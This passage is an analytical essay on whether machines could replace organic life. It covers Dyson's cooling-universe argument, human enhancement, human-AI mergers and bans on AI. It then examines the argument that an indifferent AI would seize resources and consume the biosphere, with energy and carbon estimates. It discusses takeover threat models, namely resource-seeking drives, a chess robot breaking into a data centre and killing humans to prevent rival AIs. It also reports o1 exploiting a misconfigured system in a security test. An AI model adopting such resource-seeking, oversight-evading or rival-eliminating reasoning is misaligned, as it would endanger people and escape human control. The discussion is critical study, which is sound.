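The argument from repair and reproduction is stronger. Wilczek lists several advantages of brains over chips. Brains repair themselves and work in three dimensions, while chips are nearly flat and have to be made in expensive clean rooms. Each neuron has thousands of connections, compared with perhaps a hundred for a unit on a chip. Most importantly, brains build themselves by exponential growth, as cells divide and their descendants divide again. He says current engineering can't do anything like this with parts as complex.

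A bacterium can copy itself in about an hour from sugar, water and a few dissolved salts. No one has built a factory that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials. The most advanced chips depend on printing machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company that itself depends on thousands of suppliers. A war or an epidemic could break that supply chain, but grass would keep growing because it doesn't need one.

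Supporters of machines can answer that a machine civilisation needs closure only once, across its whole economy, and that superhuman engineers would have a long time to achieve it. Wilczek himself sees clear ways to make chips more three-dimensional and more tolerant of defects.

But those engineers could also choose biology. They would get hardware that grows from common materials at ordinary temperatures and heals when damaged. They could remove some of the constraints left by evolution, such as the size of the skull. Others would remain, because cells have to build themselves from the inside while staying alive, and their signals are slow. Living tissue also mutates, suffers from radiation and dies without a steady supply of food. And an engineer who wanted many workers with the same skills would find it harder to copy knowledge between biological minds than between digital ones.

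An engineer might well combine biology with silicon. Diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, build intricate glass shells out of silica dissolved in seawater. Engineered organisms could similarly grow the structures of a computer, or supply and repair it, while the hardware did the thinking. This would have the advantages of biological manufacturing, but the intelligence would still be machine intelligence.

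If the engineers also used living tissue for the thinking, most thinking would be organic, but a machine that designed and directed the tissue would be in control. Engineered tissue might even be more dangerous to today's organisms than data centres would be, because it could digest them and would compete with them for water, nitrogen and phosphorus.

### Life in a universe that keeps cooling

Over far longer periods, the question is whether any mind can last. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, studied a universe that expands and cools for ever. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on a particular material, so that life could move into new bodies as its surroundings got colder. He also assumed that a living community would only ever have a finite store of energy. He then asked whether it could have an infinite amount of experience. Krauss and Starkman,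 in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, set out his argument before attacking it. It goes as follows:

1. A creature cools down and slows down together. At half the temperature it lives at half the speed, and each moment of experience takes half the energy. It therefore uses a quarter of the power. In general its power use is proportional to T², where T is its temperature.
2. The creature must also get rid of its waste heat. The most it can radiate is proportional to T³, so at half the temperature it can radiate only an eighth as much. As it goes on cooling, it eventually produces heat faster than it can lose it.
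3. Hibernation solves this problem. The creature is active for only part of the time but radiates heat all the time, so it can catch up while it sleeps.
4. The creature then sleeps for longer and longer. Dyson made the share of time spent awake proportional to T. Averaged over waking and sleeping, experience then builds up at a rate proportional to T², and energy use is proportional to T³.

Suppose the temperature falls with time t as 1/tᵖ, where p sets how fast it cools. Total experience grows without limit if p is at most 1/2, and total energy use stays finite if p is greater than 1/3. Any p between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore gives endless experience on a finite supply of energy.

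The future can be divided into stages, with the universe 32 times older at the end of each stage than at its start. If p = 0.4, each stage contains twice as much experience as the one before it and uses half as much energy. If the first stage uses half of the stored energy, the next uses a quarter, the next an eighth, and the store never runs out.

Krauss and Starkman's most serious objection concerns the expansion of the universe. Dyson had assumed that it would not speed up, but in 1998 astronomers found evidence that it is accelerating. If the cause is a constant energy in empty space, as the evidence suggests, faint radiation will always keep the universe from cooling below about 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. A creature could get colder than that only by using energy for refrigeration. Each moment of experience would then require a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store could support only a finite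 number of moments. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), citing a later text by Dyson, also states that his scenario fails if the acceleration continues.

Krauss and Starkman argue that hibernation would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. A sleeping creature needs an alarm clock to wake it, but the clock uses energy and eventually breaks, and the creature can't repair it while asleep. A finite civilisation also has a finite memory, so it must keep erasing old thoughts to make room for new ones. Each erasure gives off heat and leaves the system in a lower energy state, and a finite system has only a limited number of these states. They conclude that a finite civilisation can perform only a finite number of computations.

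Dyson (2001) replied in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* that this last argument applies to digital life but not to analogue life. A digital system stores information in separate states with fixed energy gaps between them. Once the temperature is far below the gap, the system can no longer change state. An analogue system can store information in continuous quantities. Dyson's example was the Black Cloud, a living cloud of dust grains from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, whose grains exchange electric and magnetic signals. As the cloud cools it can expand, and the number of states open to each grain grows with the cloud's size to the power 3/2, so it would never run out of states. A cloud that grew four times as wide, for example, would have eight times as many states per grain. Krauss and Starkman had not conceded, but Dyson thought both sides might be right because they were making different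 assumptions about life.

This dispute gives only limited support to the case for organic life. Brains may be partly analogue, but the survivor Dyson imagined is a cloud of dust, and he expected life to give up its "extravagant flesh-and-blood habits" in a cold universe. If someone built such a cloud, it would count as machine intelligence under the definition used here. It would also face the minimum temperature that an accelerating universe imposes. Dyson's reply does, however, challenge the assumption that the last minds will be digital.

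Krauss and Starkman also put the limits they describe more than 10⁵⁰ years away, and even the longest-lived stars will burn out after about 10¹⁴ years. A forecast for the next few billion years can assume plenty of sunlight.

### Enhanced humans

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) imagines people and other animals, which he calls "organic robots", improving themselves by rewriting their own genes. He expects changes to embryos to work slowly, over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Editing the genes of living adults could be much faster, because a person who became cleverer could use the gain to design the next change. Future people might also grow new neurons and enlarge their skulls to hold them. If this worked, it would weaken Rees's claim that organic brains are near their limits.

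AI would help in this process. Software could simulate the effects of a genetic change before anyone tried it, and chips could supply the brain with facts and calculations. Pearce therefore expects humans to form a symbiosis with AI instead of losing to it.

Pearce's own example shows one of the difficulties. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seemed more sensitive to pain. He suggests that a person could offset this with another genetic change, but admits that the complications would soon multiply. Testing each change in people would take decades, while a developer can test a change to a program in an afternoon and discard it if it fails.

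Pearce also calls digital computers zombies, meaning that they process information without any experience, and argues that consciousness performs useful functions that they cannot. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* also ties consciousness to being a living organism. Pearce's argument is weakest where it infers from computers' lack of experience that there are things they cannot do. Programs have learned to write, translate and solve mathematical problems, though no one has settled whether they are conscious. If Pearce is right that computers lack experience but wrong about the limits of their abilities, machines that feel nothing could end up doing most of the thinking in the universe.

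In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu writes that thousands of places in the human genome each have a small effect on intelligence. He estimates, very roughly, that having the better version at every one would raise intelligence by about 100 standard deviations, which he equates with an IQ of over 1,000. (A standard deviation measures how spread out a population is, and on most IQ tests it is 15 points.) He expected such genetic engineering to have begun by 2050, with cleverer people building better machines that would in turn help to improve human genes.

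That estimate relies on small effects, measured among ordinary people, continuing to add up far outside that range. They may not, because a version of a gene that helps in one combination can do harm in another, and a brain needs working blood vessels and a body that can feed it. An IQ of 1,000 doesn't have a clear meaning either, because the scale ranks people against one another and nobody has come close to that score. Still, even a small fraction of the gain would be enormous.

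Speed is a bigger problem, because if a human generation takes 25 years, four rounds of genetic improvement take a century, and machines would be improving throughout. Hsu replies that ethics might slow the machines' progress, because engineers could not freely tinker with a machine that had memories and a will of its own. But he also describes enhanced humans, whom he sees driving change over the next hundred years, as "perhaps eventually surpassed". His forecast allows for many kinds of intelligence, but he doesn't claim that the organic kinds will stay ahead.

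### Mergers

People might avoid that race by joining with the machines. One model for this is what biologists call a major evolutionary transition. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes this as a process in which things that once reproduced independently join into a larger whole, take on different work within it, and can then reproduce only as part of it. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells, descend from free-living bacteria that went through this process. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in a 2025 paper whether humans and AI could similarly become a single evolutionary individual.

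If humans and AI systems could reproduce only together, natural selection would act on the combination. An AI system that harmed its human partners would also harm its own chances of being copied, much as a mitochondrion gains nothing by killing its cell. This would be a better guarantee than friendliness because it wouldn't depend on anyone's intentions. But heavy use of AI doesn't by itself create this mutual dependence. At present, people have children without the help of AI, and a company can copy a model whether or not any particular family has children.

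Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser who has worked on Landry's ideas, objects that the organic part would not last. He argues that each part of a machine economy survives by contributing something. Motors already do heavy work better than muscles, and computers process and share information faster than brains. Human bodies can't help make chips inside furnaces and chemical plants because the conditions would kill them. Combinations of humans and machines might exist for a while, but those with less organic matter would do better, until only machines remained.

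Mitochondria provide some support for his view. They have survived for well over a billion years but lost most of their genes, and a human mitochondrion now has only 37. A merged humanity could survive in the same sense, as a small part that does one job for a larger system.

The objection's weakest assumption is that one kind of component will be best at everything. Computers combine different kinds of processor because each is better at some tasks, and Ellen grants that brains use energy more efficiently than hardware. Organic life might also contribute something other than labour. James Lovelock suggested that machines would need living things to keep the planet cool. Or machines might keep living bodies because they value the experience of having one. These replies hold only if the advantage or the preference lasts. If machines compete without restraint for long enough, and engineers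 can match everything tissue does, Ellen's conclusion follows.

Noema's *After The Human* argues for closer symbiosis through brain implants, synthetic biology and robots made of living cells. Neurons grown on chips provide the most direct test of whether living tissue is worth including in a computer. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues, many of them at the Australian company Cortical Labs, connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. The cultures began to produce longer rallies within about five minutes, though they still missed often.

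In 2023 another team, led by Feng Guo at Indiana University, connected a brain organoid, a small ball of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, to a computer. They used the system to identify which of eight speakers had pronounced a vowel. Its accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% after training, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An ordinary program handled much of the identification by learning to interpret the tissue's responses. Cortical Labs has since started selling a computer with living neurons, and says it can keep them alive for up to six months.

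These experiments show that neurons can adapt outside a body, and that they may need few examples to do it. But a cheap conventional chip does the same tasks better. The cells also need warmth, nutrients and waste removal, and any comparison with silicon should include the energy these require. Nobody has yet shown that neurons in a dish keep the efficiency of a brain. Neurons will keep a place in computing only if they outperform conventional hardware at something people want, and continue to do so as the hardware improves.

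### Deciding not to build successors

All of this assumes that people will build machines capable of replacing them, but they could decide not to. People have held back from some technologies that seemed within reach. Three decades after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, nobody has presented credible evidence of a cloned human. People can also continue to hold back after someone goes ahead. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies. Other scientists condemned him, a court sent him to prison, and no general rush to edit embryos followed.

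However, cloning a person brings little profit or power, while advanced AI may bring a great deal of both. A lasting decision would have to hold in every country able to build such machines, including those at war or afraid of one. It would be easiest to enforce while the work needs rare chips and huge data centres that inspectors can find. If computing keeps getting cheaper, smaller groups could break the rule, and inspectors would have to search more places. The authorities could stop He after his experiment, but after an AI breach they might not be able to stop a self-sufficient machine economy.

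A ban could last for ever if its risk of failure kept falling, whereas a ban with a constant risk will almost certainly fail eventually. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% in the first century and halves in every century after that. The ban then has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever, because the risks in all later centuries add up to only about another 1%. People would have to improve enforcement faster than the forbidden technology became easier to build, and keep doing so after forgetting why their ancestors were worried.

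The most dependable enforcer might be a machine that applied the same rules indefinitely. But if people could not overrule it, they would have given up the control it was meant to preserve.

People could also accept powerful machines but refuse to make them self-sufficient. They might, for example, have humans carry out one essential step in chip production. Machines could then do most of the thinking while still needing people, which in Lo and Zhao's model is enough to keep the human population above zero. The arrangement would last only until the machines worked out how to do that step themselves, and every company would save money by automating it.

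## Why an indifferent machine might use up living things

A machine economy that could run without people would have no practical reason to keep them alive. That alone would not make it dangerous, because it might have no reason to harm them either. According to the indifference argument, it would have a reason: a powerful machine that placed no value on life would destroy it as a means to something else, or as a side effect. The argument has four premises:

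1. Some powerful machine has an open-ended goal, meaning one that more resources always serve a little better.
2. Living matter, or the land, water and sunlight that living things need, can serve that goal.
3. Taking these things costs the machine less than it gains from them.
4. The machine places no value on life.

"Powerful" here means that nobody can stop it. The machine does not have to be hostile or conscious.

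### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible.

Economists describe such a goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games with its present computers. If it breaks into a data centre, it has a 90% chance of winning 1,500 games and a 10% chance that its owners catch it and scrap it before it wins any. The break-in is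 worth 0.9 × 1,500 = 1,350 expected wins, so the robot breaks in. A designer could prevent this by counting each break-in as a loss of 500 wins, which would reduce the total to 850, but a goal based only on chess wins includes no such penalty.

Omohundro expects machines to develop consistent preferences because inconsistent ones can waste resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could travel in circles for ever, paying for every trip and ending up no better off. A machine that can rewrite its own software would have a reason to remove such flaws. This may explain why a machine's preferences would become consistent, but consistency alone would not make it seek resources, since a machine that preferred to sit still for ever would also be consistent.

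A separate claim is that machines would want more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) because these help with almost all goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds that machines will want these resources early, so that they can use them for longer and keep others from using them. He lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that others already have. He also thinks cooperative goals and a suitable legal system could counter these drives.

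The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, but that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, including survival and the acquisition of resources. With mature technology, a machine could turn matter and energy into nearly anything useful to it, such as computers, backup copies or defences, so it might always have a use for more. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. Bostrom writes that humans might be a threat to such a machine and are certainly a physical resource for it.

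Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point in one of the field's best-known sentences. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." The sentence covers the second and fourth premises but not the third.

### Fuel, material, habitat and rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, describes several ways a completely indifferent AI would end life on Earth. They fall into four groups, only two of which involve consuming living matter.

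| What the machine does | Does it consume living matter? | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Burns bodies as fuel | Yes | Any organism worth burning |
| Takes bodies apart for material | Yes | Any organism with useful atoms |
| Takes the sunlight or the land | No | Almost all life |
| Removes people who might build a rival | No | People |

Animals already eat plants for energy, and Soares expects a machine to have a similar use for the biosphere. The Sun offers vastly more energy, but he points out that the machine could take both. He considers the biosphere worth harvesting if it holds more energy than the harvest would use.

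This test ignores what else the robots could be doing. Suppose a robot could gain 10 units of energy a day by cutting down a forest, or 1,000 by building solar collectors. It should build collectors for as long as there is room for more, even though the forest passes Soares's test. A machine with an open-ended goal would still cut down the forest eventually, once it had used up its better options or had robots to spare.

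Soares uses cows to illustrate how bodies might be used as material. People have not taken cows apart and rebuilt them as something more useful, partly because they don't know how. A machine that could rearrange atoms freely would not have this problem, though it could also get its atoms elsewhere. Soares adds that the number of cows might collapse if people learn to grow meat without them. In that case, cows would be displaced rather than consumed, because farmers would breed fewer of them.

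A machine could also destroy habitat without touching any organism. It could compete with life for sunlight by surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. The Earth would freeze, killing plants and nearly everything that depends on them, though microbes deep underground that live on chemical energy from rock might last much longer. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that rapid industrialisation could wreck the Earth's climate as a by-product, which he considers both more plausible and more important than the Dyson sphere.

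The remaining route threatens people in particular. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious danger to the first. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them forever or making every machine robust against a future rival. Plants and microbes pose no such danger, so a machine with only this motive could leave most of the biosphere alone. This motive does not require an open-ended goal, since a rival could also ruin a machine with modest aims. But it disappears if people cannot realistically build a rival, for example because the machine controls all the chip factories.

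Soares describes this killing as "disassembling" people, which makes it sound like using their bodies for material. But a machine that kills people to protect itself has a different motive and might never use their remains, in which case it would not be a predator in the sense used here.

### Would any machine want all the sunlight?

A machine that needed only a few gigawatts could leave almost all of the Sun's output alone. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that at least some machines would use more than that. He gives three main reasons.

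One argument is that hard problems require persistence, so developers who train AI to solve them also train it to persist. An example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a security exercise, o1 had to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text called a flag, but the computer had failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 found a solution that nobody had planned for. It scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target computer with a command that printed the flag.

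The episode is good evidence of persistence, but the goal was to find one flag, and more sunlight would not have helped. Yudkowsky's other example, the chess program Stockfish, tries to keep every pawn, and he notes that a version that gave pawns away when it was winning would be more complicated to build. But Stockfish never tries to obtain a faster computer, because it searches only through chess positions. Omohundro's chess robot does try, because its plans include the world outside the board. A persistent machine would therefore threaten the biosphere only if its goal or its planning also extended to things like power stations and land.

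Developers want machines that can plan in the wider world, since they hope to sell systems that cure diseases and design new technology. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or someone else would continue. One ambitious machine would be enough to make the premise true. If developers built 100 powerful systems and each independently had a 2% chance of having an open-ended goal, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did.

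However, that machine would also have to be powerful enough to overcome the other 99, which might have their own reasons to protect the Sun. Commercial pressure also favors AIs that work hard on customers' problems, rather than AIs with an unlimited appetite for resources. For a company, an AI that seized the Sun for itself would be a far worse failure than one that stopped working and withdrew. Yudkowsky's argument depends on companies being unable to get the useful kind of persistence without the dangerous kind.

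His third reason is that moderation may be unstable. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result above a certain standard. It could reach that standard by building a maximiser, a machine that tries to get as much as possible. Yudkowsky suggests that for a lazy machine, this might even be the plan that takes the least effort. But a satisficer has many acceptable plans, and its goal doesn't require this one. Its choice would depend on how it searches for plans and which acceptable one it finds first.

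He also expects training to produce goals with many parts, perhaps a hundred. If all but one can be fully satisfied, the remaining part determines what the machine does with any additional resources. Suppose this part gains one point each time the machine's power supply grows tenfold. Going from 10 gigawatts to the whole output of the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, would then add nearly 17 points. Each point takes more power than the last, but more power always adds to the score. The calculation assumes that none of the other parts gives the machine a reason to leave something alone.

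Even a goal that looks finite may not limit a machine. Bostrom's example is a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still be slightly unsure of its count, so it might build more instruments to check, and then check again. If it valued nothing else and lost nothing by checking, it would never have a reason to stop.

Even a very slight dislike of effort would be enough to make the machine stop checking. Suppose the chance of a miscount is one in a million and each check cuts it by a factor of ten. If the machine counts the effort of each check as a loss equal to a billionth of the value of success, it will stop after three checks, because the fourth would gain it slightly less than that. Designers could therefore solve the problem by giving the machine this dislike, provided that it keeps the dislike when it rewrites itself or builds a successor.

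Goals can also be local. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no use for your atoms, and collecting them would delay the milk. Bostrom would answer that even a machine whose goals concerned only one planet might collect resources elsewhere to build defences for it. This reply works for a lasting goal, such as protecting a planet, but not for one that is complete once the milk is delivered.

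Gallow also tests the general claim mathematically. He imagines a superintelligence with random desires, so that every possible state of the world gets a random score. He finds that rationality makes it more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, protect its present desires, or keep more choices open for later, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. He also argues that a resource can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

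One weakness of this result is that resources often keep choices open. A machine with a large power supply can do most things that a machine with a small one can, and more. Gallow accepts that gaining resources and keeping choices open may overlap in particular decisions but denies that they are the same. The result also depends on the assumption that a machine's desires are picked at random, which is unlikely in practice. Gallow grants Bostrom this assumption for the sake of argument, but he thinks a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. His result is strong evidence that a desire for resources does not follow from intelligence and rationality alone, but much weaker evidence about the goals that developers will actually produce.

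The first premise is therefore plausible for at least one machine, given a long enough future and many builders, but it is much less certain to hold for every powerful machine or for the first one.

### Selection for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) gives a reason to expect machines to use resources rapidly even if few of them start out wanting to. In his model, colonists of any kind spread by sending out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in what they value, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it.

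Suppose two groups travel ten light years at a time, and each trip takes 20 years. One group spends 30 years at every stop before it launches new seeds, so it advances ten light years every 50 years. The other uses up local resources faster and leaves after 20 years, so it advances ten light years every 40 years. After 10,000 years the slower group has travelled 2,000 light years and the faster one 2,500. The faster group reaches all the new stars first, whatever most of the original colonists wanted.

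Hanson expresses the end point of this race as a maximisation problem. Colonists at the leading edge choose the distance x between stops and the time T for each generation so as to maximise

x / T, subject to G(x, T) ≥ 1

G is the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip. If G were 2, the colonists could trade some of that growth for speed, and those who did would pull ahead. This continues until G falls to 1. A colony at the edge might then launch a thousand seeds and lose 999 on the way. It has nothing left for any purpose that does not help it keep up, including protecting whatever lived there before.

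The same model predicts that colonists would leave a great deal unused. Very few stay behind the frontier, and Hanson expects large quiet regions with vast unused resources and even "lone oases like ours". Selection in his model favors speed, so colonists take only what they can use quickly. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that the pressure might apply only at the borders between competing regions and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to build a model to find out (Hanson 1998, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list reply).

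Such a race would start on the Earth. Hanson finds that colonists generally should not launch seeds until growth at home begins to slow. If the first colonists follow this strategy, they will develop the solar system heavily before they leave it. Their preparations would then pose more risk to the Earth's biosphere than passing colonists would pose to a living planet far behind the frontier.

The race also requires many generations and weak coordination. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with settlement over very long distances, which would involve few generations and give selection less time to work. Hanson (2008) writes that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they could agree on a speed limit and enforce it, the slower group in the example would not lose.

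### From raw nature to computation

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Hans Moravec (1992) expects robots to spread through space until little undeveloped frontier remains. They would then compete by using the same matter in ever finer ways, gradually turning "raw nature" into computers. Moravec's robots would fill everything they occupy with computation, unlike Hanson's colonists, who leave large regions almost empty.

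He estimates that simulating one person and their surroundings would take about 10¹⁸ bits, and supposes that engineers could store one bit in every 100 atoms. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so on these figures its matter could store about 70 million such simulations. This is an extreme version of the second premise, but the same number of suitable atoms from an asteroid would store just as many.

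Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* does not mention the biosphere by name, but the discussion notes printed with it, taken by Marc Millis of NASA, are more explicit. In one scenario, humans agree to let machines use all of the Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, in exchange for a simulated world to live in, though no other species could agree to this. In another scenario, pockets of humans and other life survive in a universe that machines dominate. Some participants questioned whether nearly immortal machines would keep competing at all.

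A year later, in *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) treated the Earth as an exception, with a protected biosphere. In space, a machine that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and others use its materials and energy for their own goals. On Earth, human voters keep control through taxes and through laws built into the robots, which might also have to defend the planet from machines in space. Competition gives machines a reason to consume others, but what happens to life still depends on whether anyone can limit them.

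### Complete indifference

The third and fourth premises can be combined in one comparison. Let Y be what a machine would gain by taking a forest, C the cost of taking it (including any better use of the same effort), and V the value it places on leaving the forest alone. The machine takes the forest if

Y > C + V

A completely indifferent machine places no value on living things, so any net gain is enough reason to use them up, even a billionth of what the machine already has. If it valued a forest at two billionths, it would not clear the forest for that gain. A machine could also value some living things and not others. One that valued only people might protect them and clear every forest they did not need.

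Soares says that his post assumes complete indifference and does not try to prove it. He believes on other grounds that AI is unlikely to care about people, and he acknowledges that the case for human extinction also depends on this claim. The four premises alone show only that a machine will take living matter or its habitat if nobody can stop it, it has an open-ended goal, it would gain more resources than it uses by taking them, and it is completely indifferent to life.

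## How much living matter is worth as fuel and material

A machine gains from taking a forest only if its energy or material is worth the effort. Published estimates give rough values for the energy and material in living matter, both per square metre of land and for all life combined.

### The energy in everything alive

Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, according to Bar-On, Phillips and Milo's *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), though the true figure could be higher or lower by a factor of 1.7. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes, mostly in trunks and stems, and bacteria hold about 70 billion, mostly deep underground. Animals hold 2 billion, of which humans account for 0.06 billion.

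A tonne of carbon in living matter represents about 35 billion joules of chemical energy, according to Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*. The total is therefore

550 × 10⁹ tonnes × 35 × 10⁹ joules per tonne ≈ 1.9 × 10²² joules

The table shows how long other sources and uses of energy take to reach the same amount.

| Energy flow | Power (watts) | Time to match all living matter |
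|---|---|---|
| Human energy use today | 2 × 10¹³ | 30 years |
| New plant growth | 6 × 10¹³ | 10 years |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.75 × 10¹⁷ | 31 hours |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 50 microseconds |

The first row uses a rounded 20 terawatts (trillion watts) for today. Schramski and colleagues give 16.8 terawatts for 2013, which would increase the 30 years to 36. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, so it takes about 44 hours to absorb as much energy as living things contain.

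All human bodies together hold about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, enough to cover human energy use for 29 hours. A machine that needed fuel would have little reason to start with people. Trees hold far more energy than people do, but recoverable coal, oil and gas hold up to twice as much as all living things, and recoverable nuclear fuel holds about 26 times as much as all living things.

### One square metre

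Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. He says he hadn't redone the calculation for years. On land he is nearly right:

1. Land organisms hold about 470 billion tonnes of carbon, by Bar-On and colleagues' estimate. Spread over 149 million square kilometres, that is 3.2 kilograms per square metre.
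2. At 35 million joules per kilogram, each square metre holds about 110 million joules.
3. The ground receives about 185 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and weather. That is 16 million joules a day.
4. Dividing one by the other gives about seven days of sunlight.

Marine life holds only 6 billion tonnes of carbon, spread over more than twice the area of the land. Burning it all would release less energy than the sea receives from sunlight in an hour.

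A data centre needs electricity, so the energy lost in generating it matters too. A power station turns perhaps 35% of the heat from burning wood into electricity, and a solar panel turns about 20% of sunlight into electricity. At those rates, burning all the living matter on an average square metre of land yields as much electricity as a panel of the same size produces in 12 days. The living matter can be burned only once, whereas the panel works for 25 years or more.

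Letting the forest grow back would supply little additional energy. Plants on land add an average of 0.426 kilograms of carbon per square metre each year, according to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). This growth stores about 15 million joules, roughly the energy of one day's sunlight on the same area. A solar panel of that area captures about 80 times as much in a year, even before counting the energy lost when a power station burns the plants.

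Living matter is already available, so it could help start a machine economy that lacked other fuel. Making a solar panel takes about as much energy as the panel delivers in its first year, so burning the life on 30 square metres of average land would provide enough energy to make one square metre of panel. Once the economy had panels, their output could power the production of more.

### The atoms in living things

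Machines might also want living matter as a material. Carbon is the obvious candidate, but most of the Earth's carbon is elsewhere.

| Where the carbon is | Billions of tonnes | Multiple of living carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 550 | 1 |
| Oil | 100–300 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Air | about 900 | 1.6 |
| Coal | 10,000–20,000 | 18–36 |
| Dissolved in the sea | 38,000 | 70 |
| The Earth's crust, mostly carbonate rock | 10,000,000 | 18,000 |

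The figures for oil, coal, sea and rock come from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. His estimate of living carbon is twice that of Bar-On and colleagues. His figure for the air, 520 billion tonnes, is too low because he treated carbon dioxide's share of the air by volume as its share by weight. The table uses a corrected figure for today's air.

Carbon in living matter has one advantage over carbon in air, seawater or limestone, which has already combined with oxygen. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 million joules per kilogram, which a square metre of solar panel would supply in about ten days. A machine could avoid using this energy by taking carbon from a tree, but it could not both burn a carbon atom and build with it.

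Chips and robots need elements that bodies barely contain. By Freitas's figures, a 70-kilogram person contains about 18 grams of silicon and 7 milligrams of aluminium. The same weight of average rock contains 19 kilograms of silicon and nearly 6 kilograms of aluminium. A person also has only a few grams of iron and about a tenth of a gram of copper, too little copper for even a small electric motor.

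Bodies are richer than average rock in nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur. But air is 78% nitrogen, and machines mining phosphorus would start with phosphate ore, which contains far more of it than average rock or a body. The argument that machines would consume living things because they contain some of the same elements is therefore weak for today's hardware, though it is stronger for machines made mainly of carbon.

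### Replicators that eat the biosphere

Freitas examined the most extreme machines of that kind, microscopic robots that turn living matter into copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had warned in the 1980s of this danger, which came to be called "gray goo". Freitas calls it "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem. Nobody has built such a robot. Freitas thinks building one would take a long and deliberate effort, and that one is very unlikely to arise by accident.

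He estimates that the simplest design would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. One robot would need about 110 doublings, or about three hours at 100 seconds each, to produce a mass equal to all the carbon in living things.

Robots drifting from a single site on a wind of perhaps 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth. Releasing them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. Existing designs need more sulphur than living matter or rock provides, which might make copying up to 41 times slower, although a better design could use less.

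Freitas considers heat a tighter limit. The Earth can lose energy only by radiating it to space, and it radiates faster as it warms. When the temperature is steady,

P(robots) + P(sunlight) = 4πR²εσT⁴

The left side is the heat from the robots and sunlight, in watts. On the right, 4πR² is the Earth's surface area, ε measures how well it radiates, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Freitas assumes that making each kilogram of robot releases about 100 million joules. The robots' last doubling would have to take about 20 months to keep the warming to about 4°C, or about 12 days to keep the planet just below the boiling point of water.

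A kilogram of living carbon supplies only 35 million joules. If the robots were nearly pure carbon and had no other source of power, they would have to burn almost three kilograms for every kilogram they built with, so only about a quarter of living carbon could become robots. Freitas accepts that chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert everything.

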